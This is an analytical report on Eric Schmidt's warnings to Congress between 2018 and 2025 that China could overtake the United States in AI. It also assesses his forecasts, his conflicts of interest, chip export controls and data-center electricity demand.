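# Eric Schmidt's warnings to Congress about China and AI, 2018 to 2025

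## Who is Eric Schmidt, and when did he testify to Congress about China and AI?

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist and businessman who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Between April 2018 and April 2025 he testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to committees of the US Congress at least eight times, and repeatedly warned them that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. His standing with the committees came from his work at Google and from three bodies he chaired.

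*Losing Ground* (2021), the House Science Committee's printed record of a January 2020 hearing, describes Eric Schmidt's years at Google. After stepping down as chief executive, he was executive chairman of Google and then, from 2015 to 2018, of its parent company, Alphabet, and he stayed on as a technical adviser. In 2016 he became the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Defense Department. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile in the magazine The Wire China, describes how Ash Carter, then defense secretary, persuaded him to take the job after he first declined, saying he was busy and knew too little about the military. Schmidt led the Board until 2020. By then he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission), a temporary body that Congress had created to advise it on AI and defense.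 The Commission published its final report on 1 March 2021. That October, Schmidt co-founded a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the Commission's work, and roughly a dozen of the Commission's staff moved with him.

It is not always obvious whom Schmidt was speaking for. In January 2020 he chaired both the Board and the AI Commission, but he told the House Science Committee that he came as a private citizen (*Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2020). In February 2021, six days before the Commission's report came out, he gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a statement "in my personal capacity", which appears in the committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2022). He spoke for the Commission in September 2020 and March 2021, alongside other commissioners. The written statements for those two hearings, both titled *Joint Written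 Testimony*, are collective texts (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020; 2021), so their wording belongs to the Commission as much as to him. His sharpest line of September 2020, that China was already "a peer" in AI, was his own spoken remark, recorded in the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

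| Date | Committee | Capacity | Main warning or theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2018 | House Armed Services | Introduced as chair of the Defense Innovation Board; wrote in a personal capacity | The Pentagon will soon be unable to catch up in AI unless it adopts the technology across the department |
| 29 January 2020 | House Science, Space, and Technology | Private citizen, while chairing the Board and the AI Commission | Without serious investment, the US stands to lose its lead in critical technologies by the end of the decade |
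| 17 September 2020 | House Armed Services subcommittee | Chair of the AI Commission | China is no longer a "near peer" in AI but a peer |
| 23 February 2021 | Senate Armed Services | Personal capacity, while chairing the AI Commission | The threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies is "a national crisis" |
| 12 March 2021 | Subcommittees of House Armed Services and House Oversight, jointly | Chair of the AI Commission | China could pass the US in AI within a decade if trends do not change |
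| 8 March 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee | Chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project | AI will affect society, the economy and national security |
| 17 May 2023 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project | The US is still ahead, but Congress must pass technology laws every year to stay there |
| 9 April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project | American leadership depends on AI and energy together |

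Schmidt's later appearances varied in tone. He opened his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), for that year's March hearing, with the general impact of AI rather than China. Two months later, he told a Select Committee hearing on Chinese economic aggression, *Leveling the Playing Field* (2023), that the United States was "still ahead" and the world was "trying to catch up", according to Fox News' *Former Google CEO says AI at 'center' of technology competition*. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he called AI and energy "inextricably linked imperatives".

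Schmidt also gave a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum on national security in December 2023. The forum was one of a series of closed meetings on AI policy, not a committee hearing, so it is not in the table.

### The hearing of April 2018

China was a minor subject at the first of these hearings. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to know why the Defense Department was so slow to adopt new technology. Its two witnesses were Schmidt and Michael Griffin, who had become the department's under secretary for research and engineering eight weeks earlier. In the committee's transcript, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), the chairman, Mac Thornberry, introduces Schmidt as head of the Defense Innovation Board and adds that he is there only in that capacity. But in his *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), Schmidt had written that he was testifying as "an interested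 citizen", not as the Board's chairman or as a member of Alphabet's board.

Schmidt said the department "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem". He and his colleagues had visited more than 100 sites and met plenty of inventive people. He argued that the main thing holding them back was the requirements process, in which officials write down everything a system must do before anyone builds it. That had worked for nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, when the Pentagon led the field and could take its time. But good programmers release software early, see what users do with it and keep changing it, and Schmidt reckoned that most software is out of date within two years. He said procurement cycles had stretched to 10, 12 or 15 years.

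At the hearing, Schmidt made his case with stories. He had met a sailor on a minesweeper who was delighted that the crew had just upgraded the ship's computer from Windows 95 to Windows XP, released in 2001. The sailor watched that computer's screen for mines eight hours a day. Department policy called for Windows 10, but Schmidt could find nobody up the chain of command who could fix the problem. At one base, 20 officers oversaw two programmers, one of whom was about to be transferred. A new aircraft had a processor that was obsolete when it was installed, and the replacement, due around 2024, would be obsolete too. A four-star general had once got a small team to solve such problems, but then lost it to another part of the system.

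Schmidt wanted reform and probably chose anecdotes that supported it, and nobody at the hearing offered figures on how typical they were. Griffin, who spoke for the Defense Department, said it would be "very difficult for me to agree more strongly", but he was not neutral either, since he also wanted Congress to loosen the rules. The chairman did not dispute the basic complaint.

One section of Schmidt's ten-page written statement covered AI. He wrote that AI was as important to the military as nuclear weapons and the precision munitions and stealth technology that came after them, and that the department was not keeping up with industry or universities. Most of its AI work was basic research that seldom reached the troops. It collected huge amounts of data but did little to label it, although machine learning at the time depended on labeled examples. Schmidt recommended a Pentagon AI center,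 which the Board had proposed 18 months earlier, to coordinate the work and supply expertise while the Army, Navy and Air Force ran their own projects.

Schmidt warned in the statement that without a broad, unified adoption of AI, the department would "soon reach a tipping point" after which it could not catch up with its competitors. This conditional forecast is vague. Schmidt gave no date for the tipping point and no way to tell when it had passed. He also did not name the competitors, and the word "China" does not appear in the statement.

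Schmidt brought up China near the end of his opening remarks, in response to anyone who might think things were fine. He said China was investing "extremely heavily and rapidly" in AI and had publicly announced the goal of leading the world in it by 2030. He did not estimate when China might overtake the United States or predict that it would succeed. Griffin said more about China that morning, focusing on hypersonic missiles.

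### Where the 2030 goal comes from

At the March 2021 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative Stephen Lynch traced the 2030 date to an AI development plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in 2017. The plan's three stages called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

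A government's target is evidence of what it wants and where it will spend money, but weak evidence of what will happen. People in Washington easily treated targets as forecasts. Later in the 2018 hearing, for example, Representative Elise Stefanik repeated China's 2030 goal to Schmidt and added, "That is not very far away." Schmidt's own forecasts, which he began giving in 2020 and 2021, pointed to roughly the same years.

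### What the Pentagon did next

Griffin told the committee that the defense secretary had already promised an AI center. He said the department had 592 separate AI projects that needed some focus, though he could not verify the count. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, two months after the hearing. The testimony is very unlikely to have caused this, since the secretary had already promised a center. The Board's earlier proposal is a more likely cause.

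By September 2020, Schmidt and his colleagues on the AI Commission were asking Congress to have the Center's director report directly to the defense secretary or the deputy secretary. Congress put the Center under the deputy secretary in that year's defense act. Even so, Schmidt told senators in February 2021 that the department still treated software as "a very low priority". In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In August 2025 it moved that office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, a position Griffin once held. This ended the direct reporting line that the Commission had asked for.

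In March 2021 Schmidt and his colleagues on the Commission had also set a deadline, calling on the Defense Department to "achieve a state of military AI readiness by 2025". By then it should have a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, faster procurement, new concepts for fighting and a design for a network linking the military services. They wrote that the greatest obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, and that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the next decade if they did not move faster.

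Most of this is a list of things to do. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to set its own performance goals, but their testimony didn't define when a military becomes "ready", so there was no clear way to judge at the end of 2025 whether the department had succeeded. What its leaders did next is better evidence. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to turn the military into an "AI-first" force, which suggests that the job was unfinished nearly eight years after Schmidt had described it. His account of a slow department has held up well, but neither he nor the Commission explained how to tell whether it has passed a point of no return.

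### His investments and his critics

Schmidt advised the government on AI while he had a great deal of money in the industry. House rules require private witnesses to declare certain interests, and two days before the May 2023 hearing he signed a form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, on which he reported "numerous investments" and posts as a director, officer or adviser of companies "in a wide variety of industries". He named four:

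- Hillspire, his family's investment firm
- SandboxAQ, an AI company that began inside Alphabet
- Civis Analytics, a data firm
- Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military

On his disclosure form, Schmidt declared no federal contracts related to the hearing, either for himself or for the Special Competitive Studies Project. Northrop reported that Rebellion Defense had won a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021, but Schmidt did not have to list it because he was not testifying on the company's behalf. The form also has no space for the size of a holding, such as his remaining Alphabet stock, which Northrop put at about $5.3 billion in 2022.

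Schmidt's two roles overlapped from the first hearing. In his 2018 statement, he urged the Pentagon to adopt commercial cloud computing, which Google sells. He also praised Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone footage, as the Pentagon's most successful effort to deliver AI. Google was a Maven contractor at the time. He disclosed his seat on Alphabet's board in the statement, but not the contract. When Stefanik asked about the protests against Maven among Google's staff, Schmidt said he could not answer because his two roles had kept him out of the details.

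Others raised concerns about Schmidt's possible conflicts of interest. Roma Laster, a Pentagon official who policed such conflicts on the Board, complained about a briefing at which Schmidt learned that a project used Amazon's cloud and reportedly asked whether the team had considered another provider. ProPublica published that account, and Schmidt declined to comment on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the AI Commission for its records and obtained hundreds of pages. The center's litigation director, John Davisson, objected to so much federal AI policy resting with one person "who has a vested interest". In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to the defense secretary with similar concerns about Schmidt's AI investments during his time at the Commission.

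Schmidt replied, mostly through spokespeople, that he had followed the rules. One told Northrop that executives who volunteer their time are "too often attacked by those with negative agendas". Another said that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and stepped out when they saw a conflict. Schmidt had sometimes raised the matter himself. While introducing a Pentagon general and a Google executive at a Commission conference in 2019, he told the audience that he worked for both and wished to disclose his conflict of interest.

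Northrop found no evidence that Google or any company in which Schmidt had invested received special treatment. That is a good answer to a charge of corruption, but it doesn't address Davisson's complaint that an investor in AI was steering federal policy on AI and that his Commission did much of its work behind closed doors. Schmidt could have followed every rule on disclosure and recusal and still been open to that complaint.

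## Was he right that China could overtake the United States in AI?

China had not overtaken the United States in AI by early December 2026. The most capable models on the market came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. This does not yet prove Schmidt wrong, because his most specific forecast runs to January 2030 and later versions run to early 2031. He also qualified all of them with conditions or the word "could". His more modest claim, that the American lead was small, has held up better.

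### What he forecast

Schmidt made his most specific forecast in his written statement to the House Science Committee in January 2020. He relied on the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries that the British news company Tortoise Media had published the month before. The index combined 150 indicators and gave the United States almost twice China's score, but Tortoise projected that, on current trends, China would overtake the United States in five to ten years. "I think that's about right," Schmidt wrote, citing his own experience and his frequent contact with China's technology community. Counting from his statement, China would overtake the United States between January 2025 and January 2030.

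His central argument in the same statement was broader and depended on what Congress did. He wrote that without "serious investments now", the United States stood to lose its lead in critical technologies by the end of the decade, including AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and 5G mobile networks.

Schmidt was vaguer in his spoken opening remarks. According to the U.S. House transcript, he said the United States was ahead in AI "by some number of months or years, and the number is not large". He expected China to catch up and "perhaps surpass" it, but gave no date for either.

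The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Former Google CEO Says China Will Surpass U.S. in AI* (2020) ended with "in 5 Years", which presented the earliest date in Schmidt's forecast as a flat prediction. The article's first sentence gave the full range of five to ten years, and its third paragraph quoted his condition, "unless trends change".

Schmidt was more cautious in February 2021. *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (2021), his statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described China as a peer in "some areas of research and applications" and more advanced in certain applications. He wrote that China "could surpass" the United States within the next decade. This forecast was weaker than the one from 2020 because he replaced "will" with "could" and moved the deadline back by a year, to February 2031.

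A few weeks later, in a joint statement of March 2021, Schmidt and his colleagues on the AI Commission wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States in the next decade if trends did not change. Read literally, that claim is about China's capability, so it could be true even if China never took the lead. Schmidt summed up the Commission's main conclusion in an interview with the Hoover Institution that month, saying America was "not yet ready to win" the coming competition in AI.

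### "One or two years"

Schmidt gave Congress his only numerical estimate of the American lead in February 2021. Senator Joni Ernst, who had introduced the legislation behind the AI Commission, asked how the Pentagon's AI strategy compared with China's. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee record, Schmidt said it was hard to know what China was doing internally and recommended a classified report to the senators. He then put the United States "one or two years ahead of China, not five or ten". Ernst repeated the figure and said a lead of five to ten years would be much more comfortable.

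In 2021 Schmidt said that the United States did not have a lead of five to ten years over China. This is easy to confuse with the 2020 forecast that China would need five to ten years to overtake the United States.

Schmidt thought the U.S. lead was small because AI spreads quickly. He told Ernst to expect China to immediately adopt anything invented in open-source AI. That is a good reason to expect a narrow gap, but it does little to show that China would overtake the United States, because a country that copies each advance a year later stays a year behind. To pass the United States, China would have to make important advances before the United States did, or build and train AI on a larger scale. Schmidt did have arguments that China could do so, most of which he had set out in 2020.

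### The evidence he gave in 2020

In the January 2020 statement, Schmidt listed five comparisons that had led him to his projection. Two described the present. China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States and about 15 times as many 5G base stations. The other three were forecasts by other people:

- By 2025, Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 1% of AI papers.
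- By 2030, China would spend more than the United States on research and development.
- Sometime after 2030, China would probably have the larger economy.

The date has passed for only the first of these forecasts. In May 2023 Schmidt told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China produced more AI papers than the United States, and more people with doctorates in AI. But a count of all papers is weak evidence about the top 1%, so it doesn't confirm the forecast. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China led in 37 of 44 important technologies. That ranking was based on counts of highly cited research, which suggests that the forecast was at least right about the direction of change. It also suggests that a country can lead in papers for years without having the best models.

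Another witness contradicted Schmidt's research spending forecast minutes before he gave it. Diane Souvaine chaired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, she told the committee that the Board believed China had "already surpassed us" in research investment. Schmidt said he completely agreed with her, then gave 2030 as the date when China would pass the United States. The Board's later statistics supported his more cautious claim, showing the United States still ahead in 2021.

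The economic forecast looks weaker than it did. Schmidt noted that China's economy was already larger than America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, so his forecast must have been about market exchange rates. On that measure, China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's in 2025, a smaller share than in 2021. It would have to grow much faster than America's to take the lead soon after 2030.

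The two comparisons about equipment turned out to be poor guides to AI. The United States later regained first place in the standard count of supercomputers, but only after Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting new machines, so neither country's position on that list means much now. 5G matters for phones and connected devices but made little difference to language models, which became the main field of competition after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmidt could hardly have known that in January 2020, but he was predicting who would lead in one technology from general signs of national strength, some of which had little to do with AI.

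In the 2024 edition of the Tortoise index that Schmidt relied on, the United States was still first and China a distant second. Under Tortoise's projection, China would close that gap by January 2030.

### How his estimate of the gap moved

Schmidt kept revising his view of the gap, in testimony and elsewhere.

| Date | Occasion | His view of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | House Science hearing | US ahead by a small number of months or years |
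| February 2021 | Senate Armed Services hearing | US ahead by one or two years |
| March 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee | US not far ahead |
| May 2023 | House Select Committee hearing | US ahead, no figure given |
| May 2024 | AI Expo for National Competitiveness | US ahead by two or three years |
| November 2024 | Harvard forum | US falling behind, as reported |
| December 2024 | ABC News interview | China has caught up |
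| April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce hearing | US has an edge, but the gap is closing |
| December 2025 | Harvard forum | China may fall behind |

Schmidt's two views from 2023 are consistent. In March he told a House Oversight subcommittee that this was a race and "we're not that far ahead" (*Advances in AI*, 2023). In May he stressed that the United States was ahead and credited American restrictions on selling chips to China.

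Schmidt's assessment changed sharply in 2024. In May, he said the United States was "well ahead" of China, probably by two or three years, which in his world was "an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. In a Bloomberg interview, he said he expected the lead to last for a while, according to the machine transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

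Schmidt's conviction that China was two to two and a half years behind lasted about six months, by his own account. "I'm now wrong," he said in another Bloomberg interview, about his new book, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. In the previous few weeks, Chinese companies had released language models that rivaled the best American ones, which he "never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model whose name is garbled in the transcript. He thought that China had caught up or was very close.

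The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that Schmidt had told a forum at the university that the United States was falling behind, and it referred to China's "newfound lead". He told the moderator, Graham Allison, that Allison's next book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area", but the article does not directly quote him saying that China was ahead. In December he told ABC that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. Quartz reported that he said in the same interview that he had previously thought the United States was "a couple of years ahead".

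One of Schmidt's estimates was probably wrong, although a gap of two or three years can close in six months because reproducing a result is quicker than finding it. He never said how he measured the gap in either case. He could have compared test scores or the release dates of similar models, or relied on what people in the industry told him, and each method might have given a different number.

When Schmidt returned to Congress in April 2025, he was less alarmed than he had been on television. He wrote that the United States "holds an edge today", though the lead was fragile and the gap was closing. He took DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that China was moving beyond imitation. He did not tell the committee that he had said four months earlier that China had caught up, or explain why he now saw an American edge again.

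In September 2025 he began to distinguish between kinds of lead. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reported his view that Chinese companies excelled at putting AI to practical use. They also released their models with open weights, which anyone could download and run, and he thought this would help the models spread around the world. But chip restrictions had slowed China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. On this view, China could lead in use and adoption while the United States kept the best models. This claim is more useful than a single estimate of the gap in years, but it is harder to judge because either country could lead on some measure.

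By December 2025 Schmidt thought China might fall behind for lack of money, according to Chang's *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. This nearly reversed his earlier argument. In 2020 he had warned Congress about the billions of dollars China's government was promising for new technologies, and at Harvard in November 2024 he had partly attributed China's progress to heavy subsidies.

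All of Schmidt's numerical estimates put the US lead at between one and three years, and since late 2024 he has mostly described a smaller gap. The gap was measured in months in December 2026, so his warning to Ernst that the lead was not "five or ten" years has held up well. He was poor at judging which way the gap was moving, and expected the lead to last just before he decided that it had gone.

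### An illustration: how much has the wait settled?

Almost two years of the forecast's five-year window have passed without China overtaking the United States. A simple calculation with assumed odds gives a rough estimate of how much this should lower confidence in the forecast.

Suppose that someone began with even odds that China would overtake the United States between January 2025 and January 2030. Suppose also that, if it did, every month in that window was equally likely. By early December 2026 about 22 of the 60 months had gone by, or 37%. If the forecast is right, there was therefore a 63% chance of seeing no overtaking yet. If it is wrong, there was a 100% chance. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

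(0.5 × 0.63) ÷ (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.39

The wait so far lowers a belief of 50% only to about 39%, because most of the evidence is still to come. If China still hasn't overtaken the United States by January 2028, the same calculation gives 29%, and if it hasn't by January 2029, 17%.

The calculation assumes that the overtaking was equally likely at any time in the window. Someone who always expected it to come late should have changed their mind less. The calculation also leaves out the size of the gap. An overtaking by 2030 remains plausible if Chinese models stay a few months behind, but becomes much less likely if they fall two years behind.

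### "Unless trends change"

A forecast that the United States will lose its lead unless Congress acts can be useful to legislators, since it is meant to prompt them to act. But it is hard to check later. Schmidt was right if China overtakes the United States, and if it doesn't, he can say that the trends changed, perhaps because people listened to him.

In January 2020 Schmidt wanted Congress to double federal research funding, and thought it would probably have to double it again. In March 2021 he and colleagues asked for non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In May 2023 he told the Select Committee that this spending was "still at 2 billion". He and his colleagues had also asked in 2021 for a technology council in the White House, led by the vice president. In April 2025 he wrote that the council still did not exist.

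Congress and two administrations did make other changes, subsidizing chip factories and restricting exports of advanced chips to China. In 2023, Schmidt told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was ahead "due to some remarkably good decisions" on hardware exports. Export controls were not among the six proposals in his 2020 statement, though he said the country should protect its innovations better. The AI Commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

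Private spending changed even more. In his February 2021 statement, Schmidt wrote that large technology companies "cannot be expected to compete with the resources of China" or to make the nationwide investments the United States needed. He was wrong about that. By 2026 American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers, and this spending may be the main reason his forecast has not come true.

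His defenders can fairly say that trends changed, so the forecast was never properly tested. But the changes were mostly not the ones he had said were necessary. As of 2023, Congress had not provided the research money he wanted, yet the United States kept its lead. That counts against his diagnosis, though it leaves the forecast open. He has also been inconsistent about the export controls. At Harvard in 2024, he said limits on hardware had "worked for a while", The Harvard Crimson reported. Less than a year later, he said they had slowed China's most ambitious work. If they had stopped working by 2024, they are a poor explanation for an American lead in 2026.

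An American lead in January 2030, both in the best models and in a broad ranking like Tortoise's, would be the clearest evidence against Schmidt if federal research spending were still far below what he asked for. If Washington had also relaxed its chip controls by then, it would be very hard to defend his forecast by saying that trends had changed. If the controls were still strict, an American lead would be harder to interpret. For Schmidt to be right, Chinese models would need to stay ahead for months across many kinds of task, since a brief win on one test could be luck. The 2021 versions of the forecast have until early 2031, but even an American lead then would not refute a statement that China "could" have taken it.

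## Was he right about chips, computing power and electricity?

Schmidt was mostly right. He told Congress in 2021 that American AI depended on chips the country could no longer make, and in 2025 that electricity was running short too. Both problems were real, but he overrated 5G, and his 2025 electricity figures are inconsistent.

### Chips made in Taiwan

In his February 2021 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Schmidt wrote that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for cutting-edge chips. American companies were still among the leaders in chip design, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) led the world in making chips to other companies' designs. A hostile government or a natural disaster could cut off the supply. China was spending state money to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030.

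Schmidt advised the country to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in chips and to keep several sources of the most advanced chips in the United States. Each generation of manufacturing technology packs in more or better transistors than the last. He asked Congress for grants and a 40% refundable tax credit for chip plants. If a refundable credit is larger than a company's tax bill, the government pays the company the difference. He also wanted another $12 billion over five years for chip research and infrastructure.

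Congress had authorized chip subsidies the month before but had not funded them. It did so in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which included $39 billion for factories, about $11 billion for Commerce Department research programs and a 25% tax credit that companies could take as cash. President Trump later threatened to repeal the act, but in July 2025 he signed a tax law that raised the credit to 35% for plants entering service from 2026. The law kept the requirement that construction start by the end of 2026. Schmidt therefore got most of what he asked for, though the research money has been less secure. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion from the nonprofit that was to run a national chip research center.

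TSMC had announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, before either the act or Schmidt's statement, but afterward it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion by March 2025. The first plant began mass production in late 2024. Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025 that the plant had cost four times as much as one in Taiwan. TSMC's finance chief had given a similar ratio in 2023, but only for buildings and facilities, while most of a chip plant's cost is equipment. At the same hearing, an executive of the American memory-chip maker Micron put the overall cost gap with Asian competitors at 35% to 45%.

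### Is there a two-generation gap?

In late 2025, China was between two and three generations behind Taiwan in chipmaking. Recent generations are called 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometers, although these names no longer measure any part of the chip. Taiwan's TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometers in late 2025. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 7 nanometers by 2023. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip made with a better SMIC process that still fell short of other companies' 5-nanometer chips.

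TSMC's first Arizona plant has a smaller lead over SMIC. It makes 4-nanometer chips, a refinement of the 5-nanometer generation, so it is at most one generation ahead. Intel began production in Arizona in 2025 with a process it places in the 2-nanometer class, but TSMC still made the leading AI chips. Schmidt's two-generation lead therefore depends mainly on Taiwan being on America's side, a dependence he had described as a weakness in 2021.

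Comparing chips by generation also leaves out how many are produced. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia, the leading American designer, was selling millions.

Export controls explain part of China's difficulty. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the first version. The Dutch government has also kept ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling them to China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

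American policy has moved in both directions since then. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had allowed. The Commerce Department then tightened the rules again, requiring licenses from 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese AI companies had been using data centers abroad to get computing power from Nvidia chips without importing them.

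### Computing power for universities, and 5G

Schmidt also worried in 2021 that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest AI breakthroughs. This was a good forecast, since a handful of companies now build nearly all the leading models. His remedy was a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students subsidized computing power along with government data. Congress had already set up a task force to plan it.

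The task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, using computing time from federal agencies and companies, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed the bill to make it permanent. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year, so even the full version could have helped academics study and test AI models, but not compete with the companies that build the largest ones.

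Schmidt's warning about 5G mobile networks was more dramatic. He wrote that the United States could not just wait for 6G or 7G, because "competitive advantage surrendered now is likely lost forever". He wanted the government to spend the $81 billion from a recent auction of radio frequencies on building networks, consider sharing military frequencies with industry, and require auction winners to build quickly.

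China did build far more 5G than the United States, with over four million base stations by the end of 2024. But this did little for its AI models, because companies train them inside data centers, where cables connect the chips. Chatbots don't need 5G either, since their answers are small amounts of text that a 4G phone can receive easily. Schmidt expected 5G and AI together to bring new abilities to phones and other devices. Fast mobile networks may yet matter for drones and robots, but five years later his warning looks badly overstated.

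### "Energy in all forms"

In 2021, Schmidt mentioned electric networks as something AI could improve, but electricity supply was not among the shortages he stressed. By April 2025, electricity supply was half of his argument. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called a hearing of the full committee after he heard Schmidt speak about his latest book at the Library of Congress.

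Schmidt told the members that the industry needed "energy in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever", and quickly, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He said newer AI systems need much more computing power than the early ChatGPT because they work through a problem in thousands of steps. He also said that China must not reach superintelligence first.

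Schmidt said companies were planning data centers of 10 gigawatts, against one gigawatt for an average American nuclear plant. One gigawatt is about right for a single reactor, but many plants have more than one, and the average plant is closer to two gigawatts. Slocum (2025), of the consumer group Public Citizen, told another House panel that month that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, as much as 14 million households. At that rate, a data center drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use as much electricity as about seven million households.

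Schmidt gave these figures in the room and in his written statement:

| Figure | Date | Source he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Single data centers of 10 gigawatts | Being planned | None |
| Single data centers of "1 to 5, even up to 10 gigawatts" (written statement) | Under discussion | None |
| Single data centers of 5 gigawatts | Current need | None |
| 29 more gigawatts for data centers | By 2027 | An unnamed estimate that he thought "most likely" |
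| 67 more gigawatts for data centers | By 2030 | The same estimate |
| 90 gigawatts for the United States | Within 3 to 5 years | None |
| A rise in the industry's share of electricity from 3% to 9% (printed as 99%) | None | "Many people" |
| Potentially 100 times more energy for computing (written statement) | None | None |

In the official transcript, Schmidt says that the industry's share of electricity would rise to "99 percent", and Futurism's *Power Hungry* repeated the number. He almost certainly said or meant 9%, which Representative Rick Allen gave later in the hearing as a possible share for about 2030. Schmidt's starting figure of 3% was too low, because data centers had already reached 4.4% in 2023.

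The 29 and 67 gigawatts seem to be separate additions. Their total of 96 roughly matches the 90 he gave later, but not his 9%. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assume that data centers draw about half of their maximum power on average. At that rate, another 96 gigawatts would use about 420 terawatt-hours a year and bring data centers to between 13% and 14% of American electricity, if nothing else grew. At full power, the share would be about 21%.

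The hundredfold increase is harder to take seriously. Schmidt didn't say what he was multiplying, but 100 times the electricity data centers used in 2023 would be more than four times the country's supply.

### The argument over renewables

Nobody on the panel disputed that the country needed more power, but they disagreed about which kinds and who would pay. Republicans on the committee mostly wanted gas, coal and nuclear plants that can run at any hour. Democrats objected that the Trump administration and its allies in Congress were about to make new power scarcer by cutting support for renewables and putting tariffs on steel and aluminum.

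David Turk, who had been deputy energy secretary under President Biden, made the most detailed case for keeping that support. In written testimony published with the *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, he argued that solar, wind and batteries were the quickest way to power new data centers. Federal forecasters expected renewables and storage to supply 93% of the generating capacity added in 2025. Gas was plentiful, but gas turbines were scarce, with manufacturers' orders stretching beyond 2029. He also cited an estimate that repealing two tax credits for clean power would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year.

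Some of Turk's evidence on gas came from the head of NextEra Energy, who put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, three times what the company had paid for one completed in 2022. NextEra is one of the largest builders of wind and solar power, so it gains from the argument that gas is expensive, but it also has direct experience of gas costs because it runs 26 gigawatts of gas plants.

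Schmidt agreed with much of this. When Representative John Joyce said renewables could not provide steady power, he answered "Not correct", because wind and solar with batteries now cost roughly as much as new gas. He suggested buying the cheap solar panels that China was allegedly dumping. But he expected the country to rely mainly on gas plants plus renewables. When a member asked about the turbine backlog, he said he lacked the expertise to give a precise answer. That left a gap in his plan, since the backlog could delay the gas plants in the years he was most worried about.

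He placed his long-term hopes in nuclear power. He called small modular reactors "the right answer" but noted that the country had none in use, and he didn't expect abundant fusion power until 2040 to 2045. He told the committee that he had invested in one fusion company and chaired another. By the end of 2025 he also chaired Bolt Data & Energy, which planned to build data centers and power plants in Texas.

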